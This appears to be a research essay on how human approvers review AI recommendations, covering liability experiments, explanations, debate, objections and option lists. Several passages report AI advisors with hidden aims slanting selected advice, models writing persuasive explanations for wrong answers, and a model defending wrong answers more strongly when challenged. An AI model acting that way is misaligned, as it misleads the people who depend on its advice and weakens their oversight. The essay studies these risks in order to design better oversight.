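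Accountability is a weaker reason for requiring human approval than it seems. With a signature, the public knows whom to blame, but signing improves the decision only if the person had the time and information to decide otherwise. An engineer who approves forty recommendations a day can justify very few of them herself, so holding her responsible for all forty mainly protects whoever set her workload from blame.

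The argument from skill is that people who always follow an AI will lose the ability to do without it, leaving the organisation with nobody to take over when the AI fails. This is plausible, but the two syntheses can't settle it. Vaccaro and colleagues say their 2026 estimates don't establish how collaboration affects skill retention. Even if the worry is justified, the approver doesn't have to practise on live decisions, where mistakes harm people. The engineer could work through past cases with known outcomes, much as pilots rehearse emergencies in a simulator.

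The last reason for approvers to keep their own judgment is that it protects against an advisor that is systematically wrong or has aims of its own. An accuracy of 90% doesn't show where the other 10% falls. If the advisor misjudges one type of bearing, it will do so in every city it advises, whereas engineers working separately would make different mistakes. An advisor with its own aims could be honest about the 99 decisions in 100 that don't matter to it and slant its advice on the other one. Its excellent record would be little evidence about that decision. This argument grows stronger as the AI improves, because a long record of good advice persuades people to stop checking.

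An approver does not guarantee such protection, however. Older research described in In-Mind found that faulty automated advice led experienced pilots into dangerous decisions in simulators and led radiologists to miss cancers. In the experiment on advisors with hidden objectives, most people called the advisor that misled them helpful. To catch a slanted recommendation, an approver needs evidence the advisor didn't select, such as evidence from her own inspection or from a second system made by a different developer.

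### When disagreeing becomes a legal risk

All of these reasons hold only if an approver who disagrees with the AI will act on that disagreement. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that doctors have a motive not to.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a 2020 experiment in which 2,000 American adults read about a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the physician had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated how reasonable the physician's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Americans in 2023 and added German samples. The table groups the American ratings by the dose the patient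 received.

| Dose the patient received | 2020: AI recommended it | 2020: AI recommended the other dose | 2023: AI recommended it | 2023: AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | 5.09 | 3.87 | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Each row compares the same treatment and the same harm. Agreement between the physician's choice and the AI's advice raised the rating by 1.22 points in 2020 and by 0.42 in 2023, for both doses. The effect shrank by about two thirds, though the two surveys worded the question somewhat differently. The German results were less consistent. German physicians, who resemble the experts that German courts appoint, judged the unusual dose significantly less reasonable when it went against the AI's advice, but showed no clear difference in how they judged the standard dose.

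The effect is clearer in verdicts than in ratings. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had found it. Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) reports that in a second case, about a missed lung cancer, 79% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

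Jurors have some reason to be stricter in these cases, since a warning from an accurate system ought to make a doctor look again. But fewer ruled against the radiologist after learning the AI's error rate, which suggests that they also overestimate how accurate such systems are. Jurors also consider whether the doctor visibly made up her own mind. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports an experiment in which 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed a similar bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that she had failed in her duty when she read the scan once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53% when she had also read it beforehand.

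These are reactions to short written stories, without lawyers or expert witnesses, and Bettelheim reports that there are few real precedents. Doctors are still taking the risk seriously, and in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

Incentives favor agreeing with the AI. A doctor who rightly overrules it usually gets no credit, but if she is wrong, its warning becomes evidence against her in a lawsuit. Ordering another scan protects her, while the patient and the insurer bear the cost. Grayson Baird, who worked on the brain-bleed studies, says of AI in the Penn State article that for radiologists "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high".

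A better-written recommendation can't fix this. Even if the advisor sets out the evidence so clearly that a radiologist becomes 95% sure its warning is a false alarm, she still has good reason to act on the warning, and her approval will look exactly like deference. The bridge engineer is in the same position if, after a failure, colleagues would ask why she refused "replace now", but would never ask why she replaced a bearing that had years left. An organisation that wants their judgment has to protect reasonable refusals, for example by recording their reasons and the advisor's error rate, before it works on the wording of reports.

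### Which decisions justify the cost

Independent judgment takes time, and on questions of fact it can also lower accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues put a radiologist's reading at about $10 per patient and calculated when it was worth paying for. For one common finding, when they assumed that a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, the best policy left almost every case to the AI. At a high enough assumed cost, the best policy involved radiologists in 51% of cases.

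If an AI is more accurate than its approvers on frequent factual questions with checkable outcomes, the organisation should usually accept its answers. Staff can then review the cases where the AI is unsure, and a random sample of the rest to check whether it is still as accurate. Asking approvers to judge every case themselves would take more time and probably produce more errors.

An organisation may sensibly accept slightly lower average accuracy to keep the approver as an independent check on the advisor when a decision depends on values that nobody with authority has settled, or on facts that only the approver is likely to notice. The same is true when a decision is rare, high-stakes and hard to reverse, because the advisor's record then contains few comparable cases and one slanted recommendation could do more damage than many small errors.

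Many decisions, like the bridge repair, contain parts of both kinds. The engineer can leave the forecasts to an advisor with a good record and spend her time on information it lacks, such as next year's traffic. If the council hasn't set a figure for a sudden failure, she should choose one herself before she sees which option that figure favours.

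## Do reasons for and against a recommendation help the approver catch errors?

An engineer with one hour to review the advisor's report should spend it where the advisor is most likely to be wrong. Designers often have the advisor explain its recommendation, hoping that a bad recommendation will come with visibly bad reasons. This sometimes works, but in many experiments the reasons mainly made people more willing to agree.

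### Why one-sided explanations persuade

Bansal, Wu and colleagues ran experiments with 1,626 people for *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people were, so copying its answers would do little to improve a person's accuracy. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an LSAT answer.

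On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Explanations barely changed the average because they improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. The LSAT questions showed the same pattern, but the book reviews did not, possibly because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help.

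An explanation that only persuades can still raise accuracy. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions it makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. If the advisor is right 90% of the time, accuracy rises by 8 points (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10). If the advisor is right half the time, accuracy doesn't change. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in the earlier studies where explanations helped, the AI alone had outperformed both people working alone and people working with the AI. An organisation that measures only accuracy could therefore adopt explanations that make its approvers worse at catching errors and consider the change a success.

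In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that showing people an explanation after the AI's answer raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. They gave 27 people visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could revise their answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the AI's answer and was 49% after the explanation. Confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, stayed flat when the answer appeared (3.66, then 3.61) and rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

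Doctors may be susceptible to the same effect. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care physicians and laypeople judged medical images. In that study, explanations did more harm than good in some situations.

### When reasons make checking cheaper

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) offers a simple theory of these results: an explanation helps only as far as it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Knowing how the AI reached its answer is not enough. Most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation, so the theory predicts that most explanations won't help.

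*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with 731 people that fit the theory. Participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations led people to accept its wrong answers less often in hard mazes, but made no difference in easy ones. People also accepted wrong answers less often when the researchers made the explanations easier to follow or paid more for correct answers.

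Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by how much effort each option takes. A person can solve the maze herself, check the AI's solution, or just accept it. In a small maze, checking takes about as much effort as solving, so an explanation saves her little. In a large maze, checking whether a proposed route hits a wall is far easier than finding a route. They argue that many earlier studies found no benefit because checking the explanations took as much work as doing the task. An argument about a reading passage, for example, is hard to assess without reading the passage.

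The LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues gives the most encouraging result for written reasons. They randomly assigned 80 people to four groups and chose ten questions, six of which the AI answered correctly.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected the AI's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
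| Explanation written by a person | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation written by the AI | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

With the AI's own explanations, people accepted more right answers and also corrected more wrong ones. If the explanations had only made the AI more persuasive, people would have accepted more of its wrong answers too. They were also more accurate than the AI, which scored 60%. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to test an argument about it, so a reader can find a faulty step. In a companion experiment on the visual puzzles, people who read AI-written explanations corrected only 16% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for people who saw probabilities, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.055 across all the formats).

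The comparison between the tasks is imperfect. Each group had only 20 people, and the explanations may have differed in quality because they came from different models, ChatGPT-5 for the LSAT and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzles. Even in the best group, people missed more than half of the AI's errors.

The bridge engineer can check a reason such as "the sensor recorded 16 millimetres of wear, and photograph 4 shows the bearing" in a minute. "The forecasting model gave most weight to traffic" may be true, but she would have to redo the forecast to check whether that weight was right. A report full of reasons like the second gives her more to read without helping her catch errors.

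### Reasons for rejecting an idea

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested written reasons on decisions that mix facts with opinion, unlike LSAT questions, which have right answers. The researchers, from Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington, asked 228 people to screen 48 entries to a health-equity competition and pass or reject each one. The competition was run by MIT Solve, which funds social ventures. The evaluators were 72 MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates, and 156 students or recent graduates, although press reports describe all 228 as experienced.

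Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions, in random order: no AI, a GPT-4 recommendation alone, and a GPT-4 recommendation with a rationale of about 200 words. Evaluators could always read the full application, and a timer counted down from two and a half minutes.

Without seeing GPT-4's recommendations, evaluators made the same decision as GPT-4 54% of the time. Agreement rose to 73% when they saw only the recommendation and 75% when they also saw the rationale. The rationale made a larger difference than those two percentage points suggest. Staff considered three of the competition's criteria objective, such as whether the product had reached the prototype stage, and two subjective, such as whether the entry was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. The table shows the share of entries that evaluators passed.

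| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Bare recommendation | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Reject on an objective criterion | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Reject on a subjective criterion | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

The rationale had no additional effect when the recommendation was to pass an entry or to reject it on a point of fact. For subjective rejections, it lowered the entries' results by another 11.5 points. These rejections are judgment calls, so an evaluator can't disprove the argument by looking something up. Lane and colleagues found similar effects among the MIT Solve group and the students, so expertise did not help.

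In the different versions of the research, evaluators given a rationale did not make better choices than those given only a recommendation. The versions differ on whether recommendations with rationales were better than no AI. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* found that evaluators with bare recommendations selected higher-quality entries than those with rationales or no AI. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), which covers 3,002 decisions, both AI groups outperformed people working alone. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version in which only bare recommendations improved decisions, while rationales led evaluators to reject more entries that an expert panel would have advanced.

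That panel had four members, according to the software consultancy Okoone. Their verdicts on the subjective criteria were also judgment calls, so a "wrong" rejection on those criteria is one the panel disagreed with. The shift toward GPT-4's view is the firmer finding because it doesn't depend on the panel.

The timer probably made things worse. Evaluators took no longer over an entry when they had a rationale, so reading it left them less time for the entry itself. Evaluators who clicked around the application more were more likely to overrule GPT-4's objective rejections when they had a rationale, perhaps because they could see from it which claim to check. This fits the idea that reasons help people who have time to test them, but the evidence is weak because evaluators chose how much to click.

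### Evidence without a verdict

If reasons for a recommendation act as advocacy for it, the advisor could leave the recommendation out. In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", in which the person names a hypothesis and the system gives evidence for and against it without saying which hypothesis it favours. The engineer might propose that the bearing will last five more years, and the system would list the stable temperature readings as evidence for this and the wear measurement as evidence against it. She could then ask for the evidence for and against partial repair.

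*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) found that, in a task about house prices, people used the evidence more when they explored hypotheses than when they saw a recommendation with reasons, or reasons alone. But in some cases, many of those who explored hypotheses followed the evidence to a wrong answer. Some people who saw a recommendation checked it against the details of the house. One overruled it because the house was very old, which the model had not accounted for.

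Experiments have produced conflicting results on accuracy. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) cites an experiment in which evaluative AI improved decisions without making them take longer. In its own experiment, decisions did not improve significantly, and participants made little use of the evidence. Their thinking resembled that of people using ordinary AI advice.

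Withholding a good advisor's answer also deprives the approver of useful evidence. In the visual puzzles, that answer accounted for the whole gain in accuracy. An engineer who sees only a balanced list of facts about the bearing has to redo the forecast herself, probably less well than the advisor did. The loss is smaller when the uncertainty is about what a failure would cost the city, because the advisor's answer to that question tells her little about what hers should be. Even then, the advisor chooses which evidence goes on the list.

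### Hearing the other side

An advisor can also give a recommendation along with the case against it. Bansal and colleagues tested this by explaining the AI's two leading answers instead of one. In their pilot study, this made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but it also reduced some of the benefit when the AI was right. In the main study, accuracy did not differ significantly between explaining one answer and explaining two.

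The researchers then tried showing the opposing case only when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as the researchers had hoped, but overall accuracy did not improve. Someone who correctly rejects the AI's choice on a four-option LSAT question still has to find the right answer among the other three.

A separate system can also argue against a recommendation. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang, Lu and colleagues had a language model argue against an AI's recommendation while groups discussed it. They found signs that the groups relied on the AI more appropriately, without finding the work much harder.

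Experiments on debate give each side its own advocate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had judges answer questions about a story they had not read. In one version, two people who had read the story argued for opposite answers and could reveal short quotations from it. In the other, a single person argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing one side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they answered without arguments.

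These are the best results for two-sided argument, but the conditions favoured it. A judge who hears one advocate that is wrong half the time has much to gain from hearing an opponent. An approver whose advisor is right 90% of the time could be right just as often by ignoring the opponent. Debaters also have a reason to find flaws in each other's case, and verified quotations let the judge see some of the evidence. When one advisor writes both the recommendation and the objection, no one is trying to win the argument against the recommendation.

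### Objections that start from the approver's values

People might be expected to dislike advice that contradicts them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, found a case in which they don't. The researchers measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisors replied to each one:

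- One recommended the option that the person's values seemed to favour, for reasons based on those values.
- One recommended the same option, for reasons based on the competing value.
- One recommended the opposite option, for reasons based on the person's own values.

The last advisor might tell someone who puts friendship above achievement to skip the party, because looking after a friendship also means not overextending yourself. When asked whom they would consult, participants chose that advisor 40% of the time, the one that matched them on both counts 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time.

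The study measured which advisor people preferred, so it can't show whether they made better decisions or even reconsidered. The researchers also inferred each person's favoured option from the questionnaire, but someone who values friendship highly may still have wanted to stay home and work. The "opposing" advisor would then have been agreeing with her. The preference disappeared when participants chose advisors for new tasks without seeing what the advisors would say.

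Still, the result suggests how to word an objection so that an approver will read it. An engineer who cares most about safety may dismiss "replacement costs €600,000 more than partial repair" as penny-pinching. She is more likely to consider the objection that the same €600,000 could make two other bridges safer. That wording could also mislead her more easily, so she must be able to check the claim about the other bridges.

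### How objections fail

The objection "Replacement is expensive and will disrupt traffic" applies to every replacement. If the advisor includes it in every report, the engineer learns nothing about this bridge from it and soon stops reading that paragraph. An objection can help the engineer catch errors only if it appears more often, or is stronger, when the recommendation is wrong.

In the selective design by Bansal and colleagues, participants saw an opposing case only on the 25 of 50 reviews in each set where the AI was least confident. Those 25 included 7 of the AI's 8 errors and 18 of its 42 right answers. The AI was therefore wrong on 28% of the reviews with an opposing case and 4% of those without, compared with 16% overall, which made the opposing case a useful signal of where to look. But a participant who rejected the AI's answer whenever she saw an opposing case would have fixed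 7 errors and made 18 new ones. If the opposing case had appeared on all 50 reviews, its presence would not have helped her identify which answers were more likely to be wrong.

False balance means presenting two sides as equally strong when the evidence favours one of them. If four bullet points support a forecast and four oppose it, a reader will tend to see an open question, even if the first four are measurements and the others are guesses. Reasonable people do disagree about how bad a failure would be for the city, so equal space makes more sense there than for a wear reading.

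Language models can also argue well for things that are false. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), models asked to explain a wrong answer made it look correct to people and to other models, often by reframing the question or picking out convenient details. If a designer requires an objection to every recommendation, the model likewise has to argue for the wrong side whenever the recommendation is right, which may lead the approver to reject it.

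Using a second AI to filter out bad arguments may not solve this. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models as judges of other models' answers. The judges were about 13 percentage points less likely to reject a wrong answer when it came with a plausible explanation. Explanations written to persuade were no more effective than plain ones, so an advisor can have this effect without intending to manipulate. The effect varied widely between judges, and two of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

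The approver also can't rely on pushing back to bring out the objection. MIT Sloan describes a study of Boston Consulting Group employees who tried to validate a language model's suggestions on a business case. The more they challenged the model, the more strongly it argued for its original answer, even when that answer was wrong. It is safer to require the case against the recommendation before the conversation starts, and to get it from a system that didn't write the recommendation.

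Finally, approvers may not read the objection. An engineer who gets forty recommendations a day, each with five objections, has two hundred objections to check, and that would take more work than deciding some of the cases afresh. Unwelcome reasons are also easy to skip. *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) describes research by Alex Chan in which participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's risk predictions to decide on real $10,000 loans. Participants avoided examining the AI's rationale when it would cause them moral discomfort. If an objection is behind a "see more" button, some of the approvers who most need to read it will not open it.

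### What a useful objection contains

These failures suggest that the advisor should present one specific objection that the approver can test. It should give the strongest fact against the recommendation, the source of that fact, and the finding that would reverse the advice. Naming the source makes the fact easy to check, and reasons helped in the maze and LSAT experiments when checking was easy. Knowing what would reverse the advice lets the approver judge whether checking is worthwhile, since she doesn't need to check a fact that couldn't change the decision.

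For the worn bearing, suppose the advisor values a sudden failure at €80 million and recommends replacement. It could write:

> The strongest evidence against replacing now is that photographs 4 to 7 from the May inspection show about 6 mm of wear, while the forecasts use the sensor's reading of 16 mm. A hand measurement would take half a day, and a result close to 6 mm would change this recommendation. The chance of a sudden failure within five years would then be about 2% with monitoring and 0.8% after partial repair, and partial repair would have the lowest expected cost. You can also choose what cost to assign to a sudden failure. If it is less than €60 million, replacement is not the cheapest option even if the sensor is right.

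The engineer can verify the numbers. At €80 million, replacement has an expected cost of €1.3 million (900,000 + 0.005 × 80 million). If the photographs are right, partial repair costs €940,000 (300,000 + 0.008 × 80 million) and monitoring €1.64 million, so partial repair would cost €360,000 less than replacement would. Even if she gives the photographs only a one-in-five chance of being right, the measurement is worth about €72,000 on average, far more than half a day of an inspector's time costs.

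No inspection will settle the valuation, so the advisor gives her the figure at which its recommendation would change and leaves out any argument for €80 million. There is good reason to use such arguments sparingly, because in the innovation challenge well-written rationales swayed evaluators most easily on the questions they could not check.

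## Should the AI offer several options instead of one recommendation?

An approver who rejects a recommendation still has to choose something else, and she can rarely work out what from her objection alone. An advisor could set out several options from the start, but two experiments from autumn 2026 give conflicting evidence on whether it should. In one, novice data analysts were less swayed by an extreme result when they could see the alternatives. In the other, critical care physicians did best when they saw a single recommended treatment, even though that treatment was usually not the best available.

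### Seeing the analyses an agent didn't choose

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher who asks an AI agent what aquarium tickets cost for 50 children and 6 adults. The agent reports a real price from the website but assumes that all the children live in the state, so the teacher faces a surcharge at the door. She had checked that the agent's steps matched the website, but she missed the problem because she didn't know that the price depended on where the children lived.

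An agentic path map shows an agent's choices alongside other defensible choices and their results. To test this, researchers recruited 48 people who knew some statistics but lacked the expertise to construct a set of alternative analyses themselves. Each person considered whether having children affects how often people have affairs, and what decides fights between capuchin monkeys. For each question, the researchers had nine defensible analyses, with results ranging from negative to positive.

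On one question, participants saw a single analysis, always the one with the highest or lowest result. On the other, half of the participants saw a map of all nine analyses, and half saw a map of only the lowest, middle and highest results. Everyone gave an estimate before and after reviewing the agent's work.

| Measure | Change when participants saw several analyses | Probability that the change is in this direction |
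|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice given to the extreme result | −0.28 | 99.9% |
| Distance of the final estimate from the middle result | −0.95 standard deviations | 96% |
| Width of the range participants thought plausible | +0.02 of the scale | 74% |
| Time spent reviewing | +138 seconds | about 100% |
| Mental load from the task itself (1 to 9) | +0.67 | 99% |
| Mental load from the display (1 to 9) | +0.41 | 95% |
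| Effort that helps learning (1 to 9) | +0.18 | 82% |

When participants had a map, the share of the distance they moved from their first estimate to the extreme result was 28 percentage points smaller. The map also made the task harder and added more than two minutes. Participants hardly widened the range of answers they thought plausible, even though they had just seen that equally defensible methods could give opposite results.

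The study's design made some of the benefit likely. The single analysis was always extreme, whereas every map included the middle result, so participants with a map had a more moderate figure to settle on. An ordinary agent would often report a less extreme result and mislead people less. Because the questions had no agreed answer, the researchers could measure how strongly the extreme result influenced people, but not whether the map made them more accurate.

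Nine analyses were not clearly better than three. They lowered the weight of advice by a further 0.08, but the difference could plausibly be anywhere from a reduction of 0.25 to an increase of 0.10. With only 24 people in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest advantage for either version.

The best argument for showing alternatives is that people seldom think of them on their own. When researchers asked study participants what they would try next, only six named a specific alternative, such as a different statistical model. Another ten wanted to change the model or its variables but didn't say how.

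### One treatment, several, or a warning

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Physicians treating it must decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied an AI that finds 100 similar past patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations looked better overall than the original physicians' decisions, but not in several kinds of complex case.

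The researchers then gave complex cases to 228 critical care physicians in the United States, who chose from 14 to 16 treatment plans for each patient. Five sepsis specialists had scored every plan from 1 to 7, and a choice counted as optimal if no other plan scored higher. Each physician decided one case without AI and the others with one of three kinds of advice, assigned at random.

| What the AI showed | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed the AI |
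|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Sivaraman and colleagues had expected the less prescriptive formats to protect physicians better from bad advice. They cited earlier work, including *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (Altinger, Maher and colleagues, 2025), a trial in which 402 physicians saw either one suggested alternative or several.

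The only statistically significant difference between the formats is that physicians given a single recommendation did better than those given options to avoid (p = 0.002). In the preplanned analysis, which used the full 7-point scores, this difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). The single recommendation's leads over options to consider (p = 0.14) and over no AI (p = 0.077) could be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that physicians did better with any of the formats than without AI, but it does give designers a reason to doubt that a list is automatically safer.

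The 24.5-point gap between 56.3% and 31.8% is also less impressive than it looks. Physicians who ignored the AI would have scored about 47%, which accounts for roughly 15 of those points.

### How physicians improved a weak recommendation

The remaining points may come from physicians who used the recommendation as a starting point. The researchers arranged the treatment plans on a grid of fluids against vasopressors. They counted a plan as a neighbour of the AI's if it matched on one treatment and was one step away on the other. For example, if the AI recommended more than a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, one neighbouring plan would be the same amount of fluid with one vasopressor.

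When the recommendation was poor, physicians who saw it chose a neighbouring plan 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% for unaided physicians. When it was good, they did so 21.3% of the time, compared with 48.7% for unaided physicians. Taken alone, the increase under poor advice could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but the difference between good and poor advice is very unlikely to be (p < 0.001). Under poor advice, neighbouring plans were optimal far more often than plans further away.

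Physicians apparently noticed that something was wrong, looked at the patient again and moved partway toward the AI's plan. Seven wrote that the advice made them think harder about the case, and five of those seven had seen a single recommendation.

This explanation is based on six cases and on an analysis that the researchers added after collecting the data. In those cases, good plans tended to lie close to the poor recommendation. If the good plans had been on the opposite side of the grid, moving partway toward the AI's plan would have made decisions worse. Physicians also chose the exact plan the AI recommended more often than unaided colleagues did (26.8% against 8.0%), and the increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor.

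Physicians who saw options to consider adapted less. They chose one of the listed plans 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% for unaided physicians, and again did not clearly distinguish good lists from poor ones. The options to avoid also did harm. When the AI warned against a good plan, the share of physicians choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The most important difference between the two experiments is what people could see without the AI's help. In the sepsis experiment, every physician could see all 14 to 16 plans, whatever the AI highlighted, so a single recommendation didn't hide the alternatives. In the path-map experiment, the data analysts who saw one analysis saw no others. The path-map experiment therefore tested whether people benefit from learning that alternatives exist, while the sepsis experiment tested how many plans an AI should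 single out when people can already see them all. An advisor can act on both results by showing all the options and recommending one.

The added options also differed in quality. The analyses added to an extreme one had more moderate results, but the treatments added to the sepsis AI's first choice were no better on average. Always following the list would have led to optimal decisions 31.2% of the time, compared with 31.8% for always following the single recommendation.

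In both experiments, a list seems to have reduced the influence of any one answer. The single recommendation raised the share of physicians choosing the recommended plan by 18.8 percentage points. The list raised the share choosing any of its plans by 22.9 points, an average of about 8 to 11 points per plan, since it had two or three plans. Researchers count reduced influence as a success when no right answer exists, but when specialists have scored the answers, it helps only if people switch to better ones.

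Expertise probably matters, but it can't explain the conflict by itself. Most of the physicians rated themselves experts in treating sepsis and had spent at least five years in intensive care, so they could recognise a nearly right plan and fix it. The data analysts were chosen because they couldn't have produced the alternatives themselves. But the professionals in the Greenfields trial also knew the methods and still tended to follow the agent, which suggests that knowing the alternatives doesn't have the same effect as seeing them when choosing.

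The displays also differed in how much they showed about consequences. A path map puts the result of each analysis beside the choices that produced it, so people can see which choices matter. The sepsis AI described its recommended treatment only as having a low risk of death compared with other treatments. Five physicians, four of whom had seen the options to consider, asked for more precise numbers.

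A ranking might also have helped, because an approver who sees three options without knowing how they compare has to repeat most of the advisor's work. Neither experiment compared ranked lists with unranked ones, though. The path maps sorted analyses by result but didn't show which one the agent preferred, and two participants asked to know. One physician found it frustrating "to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

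### Listing the choices nobody asked about

Options usually cover only the final recommendation, but an agent makes many choices before then. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes Sidecar, a prototype built at Google DeepMind that follows an agent as it works and shows these choices in a side panel. Its "decision cards" show choices the agent made that the user hadn't specified. For example, if a user asks for a web page to organise a shared meal, a card might show the formula the agent picked for the number of dishes. Other cards suggest directions to explore. Sidecar can't change the agent's work, so users can think aloud in it without triggering any action.

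Sixteen employees of a large technology company made short videos or built small web tools, each doing one task with Sidecar and one without. On a scale from 1 to 7, their median rating for having considered alternatives they would not have thought of was 6 with Sidecar and 4 without. With Sidecar, they felt more involved in what the AI was doing (5 against 3.5) but reported more mental demand (5 against 2.5). They spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs with Sidecar, compared with 35% without it.

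Some participants caught unwanted choices while the agent was still working, but others got cards they had no use for. One designer wanted to know where the agent had got the spacing and the font, but she saw cards about algorithms, which she was happy to leave to the agent. An advisor that lists every unspecified choice would make it hard for the approver to find the few they care about.

These results are encouraging but limited. The tasks lasted about 15 minutes, participants had little at stake, and five of them mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest. The researchers tested the chat, the decision cards and the suggestions together, so nobody can tell how much the decision cards contributed. The ratings also don't measure whether people ended up with choices that suited them better.

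Naming a choice may not be enough, either. Participants in the Greenfields trial remembered most of their analytical decisions accurately and still followed the agent's lean. A card would be more useful if it also showed what the other choice would change. The bridge advisor chose on its own to count failures over five years. Suppose it had counted over ten years and each option's chance of failure had doubled. Replacement would then have the lowest expected cost if a sudden failure costs more than €30 million, instead of €60 million. With this on the card, an engineer can see that the number of years matters as much as her view of how bad a failure would be.

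### Pointing to evidence without naming an action

An advisor can also flag the moments that need attention and leave the choice of action to the approver. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared the two kinds of help in a chess experiment with about 300 players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, an AI named the best move at some critical moments. In others, it only flagged such moments as important. Players also played games without help.

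When the AI named a move at critical moments, players chose better moves there, but afterwards they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. When it only flagged the moment as critical, players improved less at that moment but did better on the moves that followed. Either kind of help was better than none. Expert players got more than 70% of the benefit of a named move from a flag alone, while weaker players gained less from flags.

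Chess is a favourable setting for flags because the AI can almost always identify which moments matter, and a player who sees a flag knows there is something to find. The harm from naming the move is also specific to linked decisions. An engineer who approves one bearing repair and moves on to an unrelated bridge may not be affected. She might be if the repair leads to further decisions about traffic and contractors, because she would have thought less about the situation those decisions start from.

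Highlighting information can also steer people. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang et al. (2024) had 32 professional pilots choose another airport in simulated emergencies. All had a table of nearby airports. Eight had only the table, eight also had ranked recommendations, eight also had hints that highlighted possible problems in red, and eight had the table with both recommendations and hints.

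In one scenario, the AI's data made Hanover look like the best choice, but the AI had no information about the heavy traffic there. Pilots who failed to consider the traffic chose Hanover as follows:

- 1 of 8 with only the table
- 6 of 8 with recommendations
- 4 of 8 with hints
- 3 of 8 with hints and recommendations

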